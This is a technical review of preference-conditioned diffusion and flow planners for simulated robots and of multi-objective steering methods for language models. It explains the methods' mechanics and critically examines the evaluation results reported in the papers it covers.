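The numbers between 0 and 1 can also be misleading. At a humanness of 0.9, the walker runs much like a person. At 0.5 it relies on one leg, as if the other were injured, and at 0.1 it takes tiny, broken steps. The humanoid at 0.1 collapses and convulses. Someone who asks for a humanness of 0.5 probably does not want a limp. The comparisons used to train the model rank gaits by how human they look, but they don't specify what a moderately human gait should look like.

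Next, Dong and colleagues cut the recordings into short pieces, 32 steps long for the walker and 100 for the other two robots. The strength model labels every piece, so a few thousand human answers yield labels for millions of steps. The diffusion model trains on the labelled pieces.

### Leaving some attributes open

People rarely have a preference about every attribute. Someone may care about speed and humanness but not about the robot's torso height. AlignDiff therefore takes a mask along with the targets, with a 1 for each attribute the person cares about and a 0 for the rest.

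AlignDiff gives every level of every attribute its own code. With 100 levels, a speed of 0.5 gets code 50, and 0.5 on the second attribute gets code 150. The network turns each code into a list of numbers before applying the mask, so a target of zero and an open attribute look different. Multiplying the targets by the mask directly would turn both "as slow as possible" and "any speed will do" into 0. When Dong and colleagues replaced AlignDiff's encoder with a simpler one, the walker's matching score, explained below, fell from 0.621 to 0.544.

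Training masks attributes at random. When all of them are masked, the network predicts noise without any behaviour targets, and guidance combines this prediction with the one made with targets.

### From a request to an action

At each time step AlignDiff does the following:

1. *Start several candidates.* The sampler fills several tables with random noise and fixes the first state in each to the robot's current state.
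2. *Remove the noise.* It denoises every candidate with guidance towards the targets. The model trained with 200 noise levels, but the sampler visits only 10 of them, or 20 for the humanoid.
3. *Score the results.* The strength model estimates the attributes of each finished plan.
4. *Choose the closest.* AlignDiff picks the plan whose strengths are nearest to the targets.
5. *Act.* The robot carries out the first action, and the process starts again.

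The distance in the fourth step is

$$D(\tau) = \sum_i m_i\,\big(v_i - \hat\zeta_i(\tau)\big)^2,$$

where *v*ᵢ is the target for attribute *i*, *m*ᵢ its entry in the mask and ζ̂ᵢ(τ) the strength that the model gives plan τ. Suppose the owner wants a speed of 0.5 and a humanness of 0.9, and leaves torso height open. A plan with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 has a distance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. One with strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 has a distance of 0.09. AlignDiff should choose the first, whatever the two torso heights are.

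Dong and colleagues write that AlignDiff selects the plan that maximises this score, which would always pick the worst candidate. Their algorithm listing takes the minimum, so the error seems to be in the wording. A smaller inconsistency is that they state the overall goal in terms of absolute misses but select plans by squared misses. The two measures can lead to different choices, as they did with policies A, B and C.

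The owner can also give instructions in words. A language model matches each instruction to the closest command in a stored list, and that command specifies an attribute and a direction. "Faster" moves the speed target halfway to 1, and "slower" halves it. Two "faster" requests raise a target of 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875.

### How well the robot matches its targets

Dong and colleagues compared AlignDiff with three other methods that take the same targets and mask. The simplest copies the recorded actions, given the current state, the targets and the mask. The second uses a transformer to predict the next action from the history. The third turns the strength model into a reward and applies offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recordings.

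The matching test draws a starting state, targets and a mask at random, then runs each method. The strength model measures the strengths in the robot's behaviour, and the error is the average gap between these and the requested strengths. A curve shows what share of trials had an error below each threshold, and the score is the area under this curve. Dong and colleagues ran the test once with labels that a script computed from the simulator and once with human labels.

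With computed labels, AlignDiff averaged 0.525 over the three robots, compared with 0.388 for the best other method. With human labels, the averages were 0.465 and 0.333. These scores are not success rates, because the error thresholds are on a logarithmic scale. For example, AlignDiff scored 0.628 on the hopper with computed labels, where the error was below 0.02 in about 10% of trials and below 0.1 in about 90%.

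This test has a problem because the strength model that measures the result also chooses AlignDiff's plans. If the model wrongly scores a forward lean as speed, AlignDiff will choose plans that lean forward and be rated fast. The other methods also learned from the model's labels, but none of them runs it before each action. Some of AlignDiff's lead could therefore come from choosing plans that exploit the model's errors.

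### What people could see

A second test avoids this problem by asking people. Each method set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn, which gave three five-second clips. Evaluators saw the clips in random order and matched each one to its level. 424 people completed 2,160 questionnaires. Three clips have six possible orders, so guessing would match all three correctly 17% of the time.

People sorted AlignDiff's clips correctly 85% of the time when AlignDiff had learned from human labels and 74% of the time when it had learned from computed labels. The table shows these results with the matching scores. The best other method can differ between cells.

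| Robot and labels | Matching: AlignDiff | Matching: best other | Sorting: AlignDiff | Sorting: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, computed | 0.628 | 0.573 | 85% | 81% |
| Walker, computed | 0.621 | 0.445 | 70% | 49% |
| Humanoid, computed | 0.327 | 0.258 | 66% | 20% |
| Hopper, human | 0.485 | 0.387 | 95% | 33% |
| Walker, human | 0.597 | 0.435 | 94% | 59% |
| Humanoid, human | 0.313 | 0.272 | 66% | 28% |

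This is much better evidence than the matching scores, and it supports the same conclusion. People could see the differences AlignDiff was supposed to produce. But the test is easy in some respects. It changes one attribute at a time, so it does not show whether the robot can meet several targets at once. It also uses three widely spaced levels, so a robot could pass by moving faster at each higher level without ever reaching the requested speeds.

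Some of the other methods did far worse than guessing, which would score about 17%. The offline learner scored 0% on the humanoid with human labels, and the copying method scored 0% on the hopper. A method that merely failed to respond to the behaviour targets should still score about 17%. The likely explanation is that evaluators could answer "None" for any clip they found hard to place, as often as they liked, according to the instructions in the appendix. If three clips looked the same, an honest evaluator would choose "None" for all of them. This presumably counted as wrong, though Dong and colleagues do not explain how they scored it. The 17% baseline applies only to people who guess, so AlignDiff's lead over the other methods partly reflects how often people declined to answer.

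The figures for the other methods need some care. Three of their printed averages do not match the rows above them, though all of AlignDiff's do. With human labels, each of the three other methods also has exactly the same scores for the humanoid overall as for its humanness alone.

### The humanoid

AlignDiff's results on the humanoid are weak. It scored 0.31 to 0.33 on matching, not far above the other methods' 0.25 to 0.27. Dong and colleagues report that those methods failed to learn any useful behaviour there, and their project page describes a baseline humanoid that cannot walk, so a robot can score about 0.25 without following its instructions.

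The sorting result looks better, at 66% overall and 73% for humanness alone. But a humanoid with a humanness of 0.1 is convulsing on the ground and one with 0.5 is moving on a single leg, so telling them apart from a walking robot doesn't require a fine judgement about naturalness.

### Changing targets, noisy recordings and fewer labels

In the switching test, the walker moved for 800 steps, and its targets for speed and torso height changed every 200 steps. Dong and colleagues measured its speed and height in the simulator, so errors in the strength model could not make the result look better. AlignDiff followed the new targets quickly and closely, while the other methods adjusted in the right direction but missed by more. The evidence consists of plotted curves for one robot, with no average error over repeated runs.

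They also had a person steer the walker across gaps and past obstacles, although its recordings contained only ordinary locomotion. The walker succeeded, but the person decided when it should crouch or lengthen its stride. The demonstration therefore shows that the controls are responsive enough to be useful, but not that the walker can solve the task by itself.

Dong and colleagues mixed random behaviour into the walker's data to test how much the quality of the recordings matters. The table gives the matching scores.

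| Share of random behaviour | AlignDiff | Offline learning | Transformer | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.634 | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.319 |
| 20% | 0.559 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| 50% | 0.384 | 0.305 | 0.281 | 0.300 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that AlignDiff is the most robust method. It has the highest score in every row, but its score also drops the most, and its lead over the next best method shrinks from 0.18 to 0.08. The copying method's score barely changes, but it was low to begin with.

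AlignDiff is less sensitive to the number of labels. On the hopper, cutting them from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered the score only from 0.628 to 0.621, though with 500 it fell to 0.526. A script computed these labels without error, and neither of the hopper's attributes is abstract. If people labelled an abstract attribute such as humanness, AlignDiff would probably need more labels.

Dong and colleagues also compared their planner, AlignDiff, with a library of policies. They rebuilt the approach of Guan and colleagues by searching the walker's 32 original policies for the action that best suited the request. This scored 0.293, against 0.621 for AlignDiff. Each policy behaved erratically when it started from a state outside its own style of walking, as happens when the owner changes her mind.

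### Making the planner fast enough

AlignDiff runs a large network many times to choose each action. With 10 denoising passes, an action takes 0.286 seconds. The clips that crowd workers compared last three seconds and contain 100 steps, so AlignDiff would need about 29 seconds to choose the actions for one clip. This works in a simulator, which can pause between actions, but it is too slow to keep a real robot from falling over.

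Using fewer passes saves time, with five taking 0.145 seconds and three taking 0.089. Dong and colleagues report that the matching score drops only from 0.628 to 0.621 with five passes, and to 0.587 with three. However, they describe this as a test on the walker, and the first two scores are identical to the main results for the hopper and the walker, including the error margins. The comparison may mix two robots, so the claim that five passes barely lower the score needs checking.

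Another option is to start from the previous plan instead of pure noise, since a good plan for one time step is usually nearly right for the next. Janner's thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), reports that Diffuser loses very little performance on a walking robot when it reuses the previous plan and runs only a tenth of the usual denoising passes. In *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025), the first plan is fully denoised only for the first action, and the planner refines the rest at each later time step, usually with a single pass. *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (2023) instead has the planner determine when a new plan is necessary.

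Reusing plans is riskier when preferences change, because the old plan was made for the old targets. A sensible compromise would be to start from noise whenever the owner changes a target and reuse plans in between. She changes targets far less often than the robot takes a step, so this would add little computation.

Other work changes how the planner builds the plan. *Diffusion Models as Optimizers for Efficient Planning in Offline RL* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) separates the slow job of finding a feasible trajectory from the job of improving it. *DiffuserLite* (Dong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author with AlignDiff, plans coarsely first and then adds detail. This saves computation because the robot carries out only the first action of each plan, so detail about the distant future is mostly wasted. Its reported speed is 122 decisions a second on standard benchmarks,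 about 113 times that of earlier diffusion planners.

*DiffuserLite* also applies its technique to AlignDiff. The project page reports a 560% increase in decisions per second, with a small loss in how well behaviour matches the targets. AlignDiff makes 3.5 decisions per second with 10 passes, so this increase would bring it to about 23. The workers' clips show 30 steps per second of video, so even the faster version might not quite keep up with them.

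## Reaching trade-offs the training data lack

AlignDiff's target strengths can't go beyond the range in its recordings, and weights have a similar limit. Suppose every recorded walk came from a robot with a speed weight between 0.3 and 0.6, and the owner now asks for 0.9. An agent that can practise could try the new weight, but a planner that learns only from recordings has to infer the right behaviour from walks made under other weights.

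Training data can contain the right behaviour for a preference weight that was never recorded. Among policies A, B and C, linear weighting selects A whenever the weight on speed is above 0.5, so recordings made at 0.6 already show what to do at 0.9. The problem is harder when a robot's best gait keeps changing beyond the recorded range of weights.

### The D4MORL benchmark

Most work on this problem uses D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million trajectories that Zhu, Dang and Grover released in 2023. Its six tasks use simulated robots. The ant, halfcheetah, hopper, swimmer and walker each have a task with two objectives, and the hopper has another with three. A program computes every reward, for qualities such as speed and energy economy. Policies from a trained library generated the trajectories, and each trajectory includes the weights the robot was following. The "expert" trajectories use the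 library's best policy for each weight vector, while the "amateur" ones use a perturbed version of it 65% of the time.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MODULI*, made two harder versions of the data by sorting the trajectories by their first weight and deleting 30% of them:

- *Shattered* data have three equal gaps in the middle. Each missing weight has recorded weights on both sides, so this tests interpolation.
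- *Narrow* data have lost 15% from each end. The planner must go beyond everything it has seen, so this tests extrapolation.

Even the complete recordings contain no extreme requests. The first weight runs from 0.17 to 0.74 on the walker and only from 0.32 to 0.56 on the two-dimension hopper, according to *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the Yang of envelope Q-learning).

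Zhu and colleagues adapted the usual baselines, known as PEDA, from single-reward methods by adding the weights to the inputs. BC(P) copies the recorded actions. MORvS(P) also takes the robot's target returns as input, and MODT(P) does the same with a transformer that reads the recent history. CQL(P) is a form of Q-learning that underestimates returns to avoid overrating actions that the recordings lack.

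### Moving away from the nearest recorded weights

MODULI is a diffusion planner that takes the weights and a return for each dimension as inputs. When the robot acts, each return is set to its highest value, which is 1 after rescaling. The resulting plans depend heavily on what actual return that 1 represents.

Suppose recorded returns for speed and energy economy both run from 0 to 10, but walks with a speed weight of 0.2 have speeds of 1 to 3 and economies of 7 to 9. If the planner rescales returns against the whole dataset, a request for (1, 1) corresponds to returns of (10, 10), which no walk has achieved. Yuan and colleagues instead rescale each walk against others with almost the same weights, within 0.001 for two objectives. The same request then corresponds to (3, 9), which may combine values from different walks but is much closer to what the robot can do. On the expert walker data,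 this change raised hypervolume from 2.70 million to 5.20 million.

They also tried a network that predicts the best returns for any weights. It did about as well on the expert walker data (5.18 million) but slightly worse on the amateur data (4.94 million against 5.03 million), which had fewer good walks to learn from.

Rescaling does not solve the problem of missing weights. Yuan and colleagues found that the planner then tends to produce whatever suits the nearest recorded weights. They therefore train a second network, the slider, to predict how the planner's noise estimate changes as the weights change:

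$$\text{slider}(x,w) \approx \frac{\epsilon(x,\,w+\Delta)-\epsilon(x,\,w-\Delta)}{2\Delta}.$$

To make a plan, MODULI does the following:

1. *Find a starting point.* It looks up the recorded weights closest to the request.
2. *Denoise in stages.* Over ten passes, it moves the weights in equal stages from the recorded ones towards the requested ones.
3. *Add the slider.* In each pass, it multiplies the slider's output by the size of the stage and adds the result to the noise estimate.
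4. *Act.* A separate network infers the action, as in Decision Diffuser.

If the nearest recorded speed weight is 0.70 and the owner wants 0.80, each pass covers 0.01. A slider output of 2 then adds 0.02 to the noise estimate.

The slider is trained only on shifts of up to 0.001, so moving from 0.70 to 0.80 is a hundred times larger than any shift it was trained on. In effect, the planner measures the slope at 0.70 and extends it in a straight line. If the robot needs to start running somewhere before 0.80, the slope at 0.70 may not reflect that change.

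The results fit this concern. The table compares MODULI with MORvS(P), usually the strongest baseline, on expert data. For each missing weight, a network trained on the complete data predicts the best returns. Return deviation is the average squared distance between these predictions and the returns achieved, so lower is better. Hypervolumes are in millions for the walker and tens of millions for the hopper, and deviations are in thousands.

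| Data | Hypervolume: MODULI | Hypervolume: MORvS(P) | Deviation: MODULI | Deviation: MORvS(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Shattered | 5.20 | 5.14 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Walker, Narrow | 5.10 | 4.85 | 0.28 | 1.45 |
| Hopper, Shattered | 2.07 | 2.06 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Hopper, Narrow | 2.04 | 1.98 | 2.42 | 1.37 |

Across all the robots and both qualities of data, MODULI had the lowest deviation on all 12 Shattered datasets but only 8 of the 12 Narrow ones. This suggests it is better at filling gaps within the range of trade-offs in the training data than at going beyond that range.

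The last row of the table also shows why hypervolume is a poor measure here. MODULI has the larger hypervolume on the Narrow hopper data but also by far the larger deviation. Good policies for the recorded weights can dominate so much of the space that poor policies for the missing weights barely lower the hypervolume.

Yuan and colleagues also tested MODULI without the slider on nine Narrow tasks. The slider raised hypervolume and lowered deviation in most of them, though they present this as a chart of rescaled scores. They say MODULI extends the front only slightly.

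### One planner for each dimension

Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, take a different approach, which is to train without weights at all. They object that recordings rarely come with weights, and that few people could supply accurate ones for their own past behaviour. TORA works as follows:

1. *Train a general planner.* It learns from all the recordings and has no preference among them.
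2. *Compare pairs.* For each dimension, a program compares the total rewards of two short trajectories and labels the better one.
3. *Specialise.* One copy of the planner per dimension trains on that dimension's labels.
4. *Combine.* When the robot acts, each copy predicts the noise and TORA takes the weighted average of the predictions.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method from language models that learns from comparisons without fitting a reward first. If τ⁺ is the better trajectory and τ⁻ the worse one, the loss is

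$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(\tau^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{p(\tau^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right),$$

where *p*ref is the general planner and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls when the specialised copy favours the better trajectory more strongly than the general planner does. A larger β keeps the copy closer to the general planner.

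If the speed planner predicts noise of 0.8 and the human-likeness planner predicts 0.3, then with weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on human-likeness, TORA uses 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. The owner can change the weights at any moment. An engineer can also add a dimension by training one more copy, without changing the others. Every denoising pass runs one network per dimension, so six dimensions need about six times the computation of one. Researchers combine separately tuned language models in similar ways.

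Li and colleagues describe TORA's performance as "competitive and consistent" compared with methods that use weights in training. This claim is modest but useful if it holds, because TORA needs less information. The result is weaker evidence about unseen trade-offs, because the expert D4MORL data used in the tests contain walks for many intermediate trade-offs. The general planner learned from all of these walks, though without their weight labels.

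### When adding predictions gives the wrong plans

The averaging step has a mathematical justification. Li and colleagues define the ideal planner as one that earns a high weighted return while staying close to the general planner. For two dimensions, it gives each plan a probability proportional to

$$p_1(\tau)^{w_1}\; p_2(\tau)^{w_2},$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the ideal planners for each dimension alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum. A noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, an estimate of how the logarithm of the probability changes as the plan changes, so it seems natural to average the noise predictions too.

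This argument holds for finished plans, but the sampler sums predictions about noisy plans. Combining two planners and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise to each planner and then combining them.

For example, suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle and its plan is a single number, −1 for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right. The speed planner uses each side half the time, while the human-likeness planner passes on the right 99.99% of the time. With equal weights, the intended probability of passing on the right is proportional to √(0.5 × 0.9999) = 0.707, and on the left to √(0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.007. The robot should therefore pass on the right 99% of the time.

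When denoising begins, the plan is almost pure noise and contains very little information about which side to take, so each planner's best estimate of the clean plan is its own average. This is 0 for the speed planner and almost exactly 1 for the other, and TORA's rule averages them to 0.5. A planner trained directly on the intended mixture would estimate 0.98. The combined planner therefore moves the plan to the right only about half as strongly as it should, at the stage when the plan's final side is largely determined. Later predictions are sharper, but by then many plans are already too far to the left. When the combined predictions are followed numerically through very small denoising steps, the robot passes on the left in about 16% of cases instead of 1%.

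Both planners in this example are perfect, so better training would not help. The averaging is exact if each planner produces a single bell-shaped cluster of plans and all the clusters have the same width. Averaging is most likely to fail where a robot has several distinct gaits, which is also where the choice of trade-off matters most. TORA may still perform well in such cases, but the formula does not guarantee that a weight of 0.7 produces the intended behaviour.

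*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) also criticizes earlier ways of combining diffusion models for dropping terms and leaving errors that are hard to quantify. It defines a separate reward objective for each denoising step and derives a combination rule that is exact for that objective. The rule assumes that each single-dimension model is already optimal, and the models must first be trained for the step-level objective.

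### Learning one person's taste from a few comparisons

Setting weights is hard for someone who knows what she likes but can't break it down into dimensions. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents her preferences with a preference latent embedding, a short list of numbers that have no individual meaning.

The planner first learns from recordings without rewards. For each piece of a trajectory, it also receives an embedding computed from the rest of that trajectory. A mask hides the piece itself because the embedding could otherwise contain the answer. The rest still shows the trajectory's general style, so similar walks get similar embeddings.

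To adapt to a new user, Ng and colleagues freeze the whole planner and start from a random embedding. The user compares a few pairs of trajectories, and the algorithm adjusts only the embedding until it fits her answers. The planner then uses that embedding to generate her plans. Ng and colleagues report that this fits people's preferences more accurately, and with less data, than either learning a reward and retraining the planner on it or using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters. One of their two datasets has real human labels, which is rare in this literature.

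Storing a few numbers per person takes very little memory. But the frozen planner can only produce behaviour like its recordings, and the method assumes that each taste corresponds to a group of similar walks. Someone who wants an unrecorded combination may get the nearest recorded style instead. The method also has no speed control, so someone who later wants to go a little faster has to compare more clips.

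The alternative is to change the model itself. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a diffusion policy on recordings, then fine-tunes it on comparisons with a version of DPO. A penalty limits how far the policy may move. The penalty is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages over the old policy's behaviour:

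$$D(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}}\right].$$

Li and colleagues' objective contains the reverse divergence, which averages over the new policy's behaviour. Suppose the old policy passes an obstacle on either side with equal probability, and fine-tuning makes it always pass on the right. The reverse penalty is only log 2, or 0.69, but the forward penalty is infinite because the new policy never passes on the left. Penalising the loss of old behaviour this way is helpful if the owner may change her mind later.

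Shan and colleagues use the forward penalty to keep the policy away from unfamiliar actions, but the penalty does this only indirectly. If the new policy moves 10% of its probability to an action the old one never took, the forward penalty is only 0.11, while the reverse penalty is infinite. The method also requires fine-tuning and storing a separate policy for each user whose tastes differ.

### A flow model trained in three stages

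Yang and colleagues aim for one model that can deal with new weights and even new robots. Their Foundation Pareto Flow Policy replaces diffusion with flow matching, which also turns noise into plans but follows straight lines. Training draws a noise value *z*₀, takes a recorded value *x*, and mixes them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,x.$$

The network learns to predict the direction *x* − *z*₀ from the mixture. If the noise is 0.2 and the recorded torso height is 1.0, the halfway mixture is 0.6 and the correct prediction is 0.8. To make a plan, the model starts from noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts. When Yang and colleagues used diffusion instead, with the same training stages, the hypervolumes were nearly identical.

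The gains come mostly from the order of training:

1. *Pre-training* uses the 70% of recordings left in the Shattered or Narrow data.
2. *Mid-training* keeps only the best of these. It takes the walks that no other recorded walk dominates, removes them, and takes the undominated walks from what is left. On the expert ant data, only 264 trajectories survive.
3. *Post-training* takes 1,000 further update steps on a few trajectories for the missing weights or for a new robot. A penalty keeps the parameters close to their earlier values.

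An extra loss in all three stages encourages the model to respond differently to neighbouring weights.

The owner can give weights as numbers or as text, such as "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency". A fixed template generates every phrase from the weights, so the text adds no information and the model has not learned to understand free-form language. Leaving out the text changed the scores little, except on the three-dimension hopper. Leaving out the numbers lowered the expert ant's hypervolume from 6.35 million to 6.07 million.

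On expert Shattered and Narrow data, the mid-trained flow policy had a larger hypervolume than Yang and colleagues' rerun of MODULI in 11 of 12 cases. On the Narrow ant data, the flow policy scored 6.24 million and the rerun 6.18 million, but Yuan and colleagues had reported 6.36 million for MODULI. Using that published figure would reduce the lead to 10 cases. The gains were also small, with a median hypervolume improvement of about 1% over 36 datasets, although the policies covered the front much more evenly.

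On the walker, the flow policy reaches a hypervolume of 5.22 million whether the training data are complete, have gaps or lack the extreme trade-offs. Either the policy recovers the missing trade-offs perfectly, or hypervolume is barely sensitive to them.

The scores for the missing regions alone suggest the second explanation. The table gives expert walker results in millions. "Trained from scratch" refers to a new model trained for the same 1,000 steps on recordings from the missing regions. The two rows cover different regions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

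| Missing region | No recordings from it | After post-training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps (Shattered) | 4.87 | 5.05 | 4.80 |
| Ends (Narrow) | 2.46 | 3.93 | 3.65 |

In the gaps, the model did nearly as well without recordings as with them. At the ends, it did much worse than a new model trained on a little relevant data. The new model also did slightly better at the ends on the swimmer, but the pretrained model beat it there too on the other four tasks. A few recordings of the right behaviour can therefore help more with extrapolation than many recordings of other behaviour.

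A large hypervolume also doesn't mean that the robot follows requests. Yang and colleagues score alignment from 0 to 1 by comparing the direction of the achieved outcome with the direction of the best recorded outcome. On the Shattered expert hopper data, mid-training raised hypervolume from 20.1 million to 20.8 million but lowered alignment from 0.92 to 0.56. Mid-training was meant to improve alignment, and it did on most other datasets.

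### Transfer to a new robot

Yang and colleagues also trained the model on five tasks and tested it on the sixth. After 1,000 training steps on ant recordings, it reached a hypervolume of 6.13 million, compared with 4.25 million for MODULI with the same training and 3.83 million for a model trained from scratch.

The results without any ant recordings are harder to believe. The model scored 5.45 million on a robot it had never seen, well above both other models after their training. The ant has eight torques to control and the other robots have at most six, so nothing in training could have taught the model what to do with the last two. The hopper should have been the easiest test, since the same body appears in the three-dimension task that stayed in the training data. The model scored 12 million on the hopper, slightly below the 13 million that a model trained from scratch scored. These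 figures need an independent check.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains could come from general practice at generating movement rather than from transferring knowledge about trade-offs. A test on ten robot-arm tasks does not settle this, because it scored only movement speed and control effort. An arm could score well without completing its task, such as opening a door or picking up an object.

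### What each change costs

The methods differ most in what an engineer has to do when something new comes along.

| Method | New user | New dimension | New robot or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODULI | State weights | Score the recordings, retrain planner and slider | New recordings, full training |
| TORA | State weights | Compare pairs, train one more copy | New recordings, full training |
| Preference latent embeddings | Compare a few pairs, fit a short vector | Compare more pairs if her taste changes | New recordings, full training |
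| Forward-KL fine-tuning | Compare pairs, fine-tune the policy | Compare new pairs, fine-tune again | New recordings, full training |
| Foundation Pareto Flow Policy | State weights or a template phrase | Score the recordings, retrain | A few recordings, 1,000 steps |

None of the planners is especially fast. Yang and colleagues measured 112 milliseconds per action for the flow policy and 126 for MODULI, or eight to nine decisions a second.

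### Programmed rewards and human judgement

Apart from the human-labelled data that Ng and colleagues collected, nearly all this evidence comes from programmed rewards, mostly in simulated locomotion. No one watched the D4MORL robots walk at a setting missing from the data and judged whether the result was what they had asked for.

The problem is also easier with programmed rewards than with human likeness. A formula for speed is just as accurate for trade-offs missing from the training data, so engineers can tell when extrapolation has failed. A learned human-likeness score is least reliable for walks unlike the ones people compared, and new trade-offs are likely to produce such walks. A planner can then exploit the score's errors more easily, as AlignDiff might.

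Selecting the best recordings would make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues kept 264 ant trajectories, fewer than 1% of the roughly 35,000 available. These are among the best when the rewards are exact, but selecting so strictly with a noisy learned score would favour walks whose scores are too high. Mid-training would then teach the robot to imitate those walks.

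## Steering language models along several dimensions

Text has no equivalent of a robot's forward velocity, which can be measured directly, so language models mostly depend on learned scores. The training algorithms are much the same as for robots.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes how a language model fits the decision process. The model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old one with that token added, so the only randomness comes from the policy. The model receives the reward when the reply is complete.

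The usual preference dimensions are helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and sometimes brevity. For each one, a reward model (a network that scores finished replies) stands in for a human judge. The names can be misleading; for example, the humour score that Lee and colleagues use comes from a classifier that scores short, casual replies higher than long explanations, so it partly measures brevity.

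In one example of steering, someone asks which animals they can hunt for fun. The trained model lists deer, ducks and bears when all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about licences and local laws when helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight, and refuses to answer when all the weight is on harmlessness.

### The weighted objective and its penalty

The standard objective adds up the weighted rewards and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, write it as

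$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply and π_base the starting model. The penalty keeps the replies close to ordinary text, where the reward models are more reliable. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)\Big).$$

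Suppose the starting model answers a risky question 80% of the time and refuses 20%. The answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores the reverse. With equal weights both total 1, so nothing changes. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, refusals rise to 45% if β = 1 and to 73% if β = 0.5. The same weights can therefore produce quite different models, depending on the penalty.

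The penalty also makes behaviour change less abruptly as the linear weights change, much as CAPQL's bonus for random behaviour does. But a compromise like policy B still never gains as much as the better of A and C.

The direct method, multi-objective RLHF, trains a separate model for each weight vector. Lee and colleagues needed 102 GPU-hours to do this for 11 weight vectors with a seven-billion-parameter model. Most other methods try to cover the whole range of weights with fewer training runs.

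### Writing the weights into the prompt

One approach is to put the weights at the start of the prompt and train a single model to follow them, as with the weight-conditioned policies for control. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, call their version Multi-Objective Control, or MOC. As well as maximising the weighted reward, it penalises any mismatch between the average rewards R̄ᵢ and the weights:

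$$\text{penalty} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar R_i - w_i)^2 - \phi\Big),$$

where *N* is the number of dimensions and φ is the mismatch that the algorithm tolerates. Training repeats four steps:

1. *Choose weights.* The algorithm picks a weight vector from a fixed list and adds it to the prompt.
2. *Generate and score.* The model writes replies, and each reward model scores them.
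3. *Work out two updates.* One raises the weighted reward and the other reduces the mismatch.
4. *Combine them.* The algorithm mixes the two in whatever proportions make the combined update smallest, then applies it with PPO.

The fourth step stops the larger update from dominating. If the two updates are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest mixture takes 20% of the first and 80% of the second, which gives (0.4, 0.8). This makes equal progress on both goals. If the smallest mixture is zero, no small change can improve both goals. Computing these updates exactly would take too long for a language model, so He and colleagues use an approximation based on the advantages, which let them train a seven-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

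The penalty treats a weight as a target reward. If the weight on helpfulness is 0.8, the penalty pushes the model toward an average helpfulness reward of 0.8, even when the model has already reached 1.5. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on the reward models' arbitrary units.

MOC still did well in tests on Llama models. On humour and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.8 for multi-objective RLHF and 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which writes target rewards into the prompt and trains by imitation. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its lead was smaller, with 10.2 against 9.0 for multi-objective RLHF and 9.3 for RiC. The comparison with multi-objective RLHF favours MOC, because MOC had 11 weight vectors and multi-objective RLHF had only five, and extra points can only increase hypervolume.

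He and colleagues also claim better control than all the baselines, but their figures don't support this. They measured how well the order of the outcomes matched the order of the weights, and multi-objective RLHF got the same perfect score as MOC, although five points are easier to get in order than 11.

### Training one adapter per dimension

The weights can also enter through the model's parameters. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, freeze the starting model and give each dimension a LoRA adapter. Their method, LambdaMix, sets each layer's parameters to

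$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + c\sum_i w_i B_i A_i,$$

where *W*₀ holds the frozen parameters, *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ is the adapter for dimension *i* and *c* is a constant. During training, the algorithm draws a weight vector, mixes the adapters accordingly and generates a group of replies to one prompt. It then uses the same weights to combine the rewards, and updates the adapters to favour the better replies in the group. Each adapter can learn from all the rewards, so the adapter for helpfulness also learns how to work alongside the one for harmlessness.

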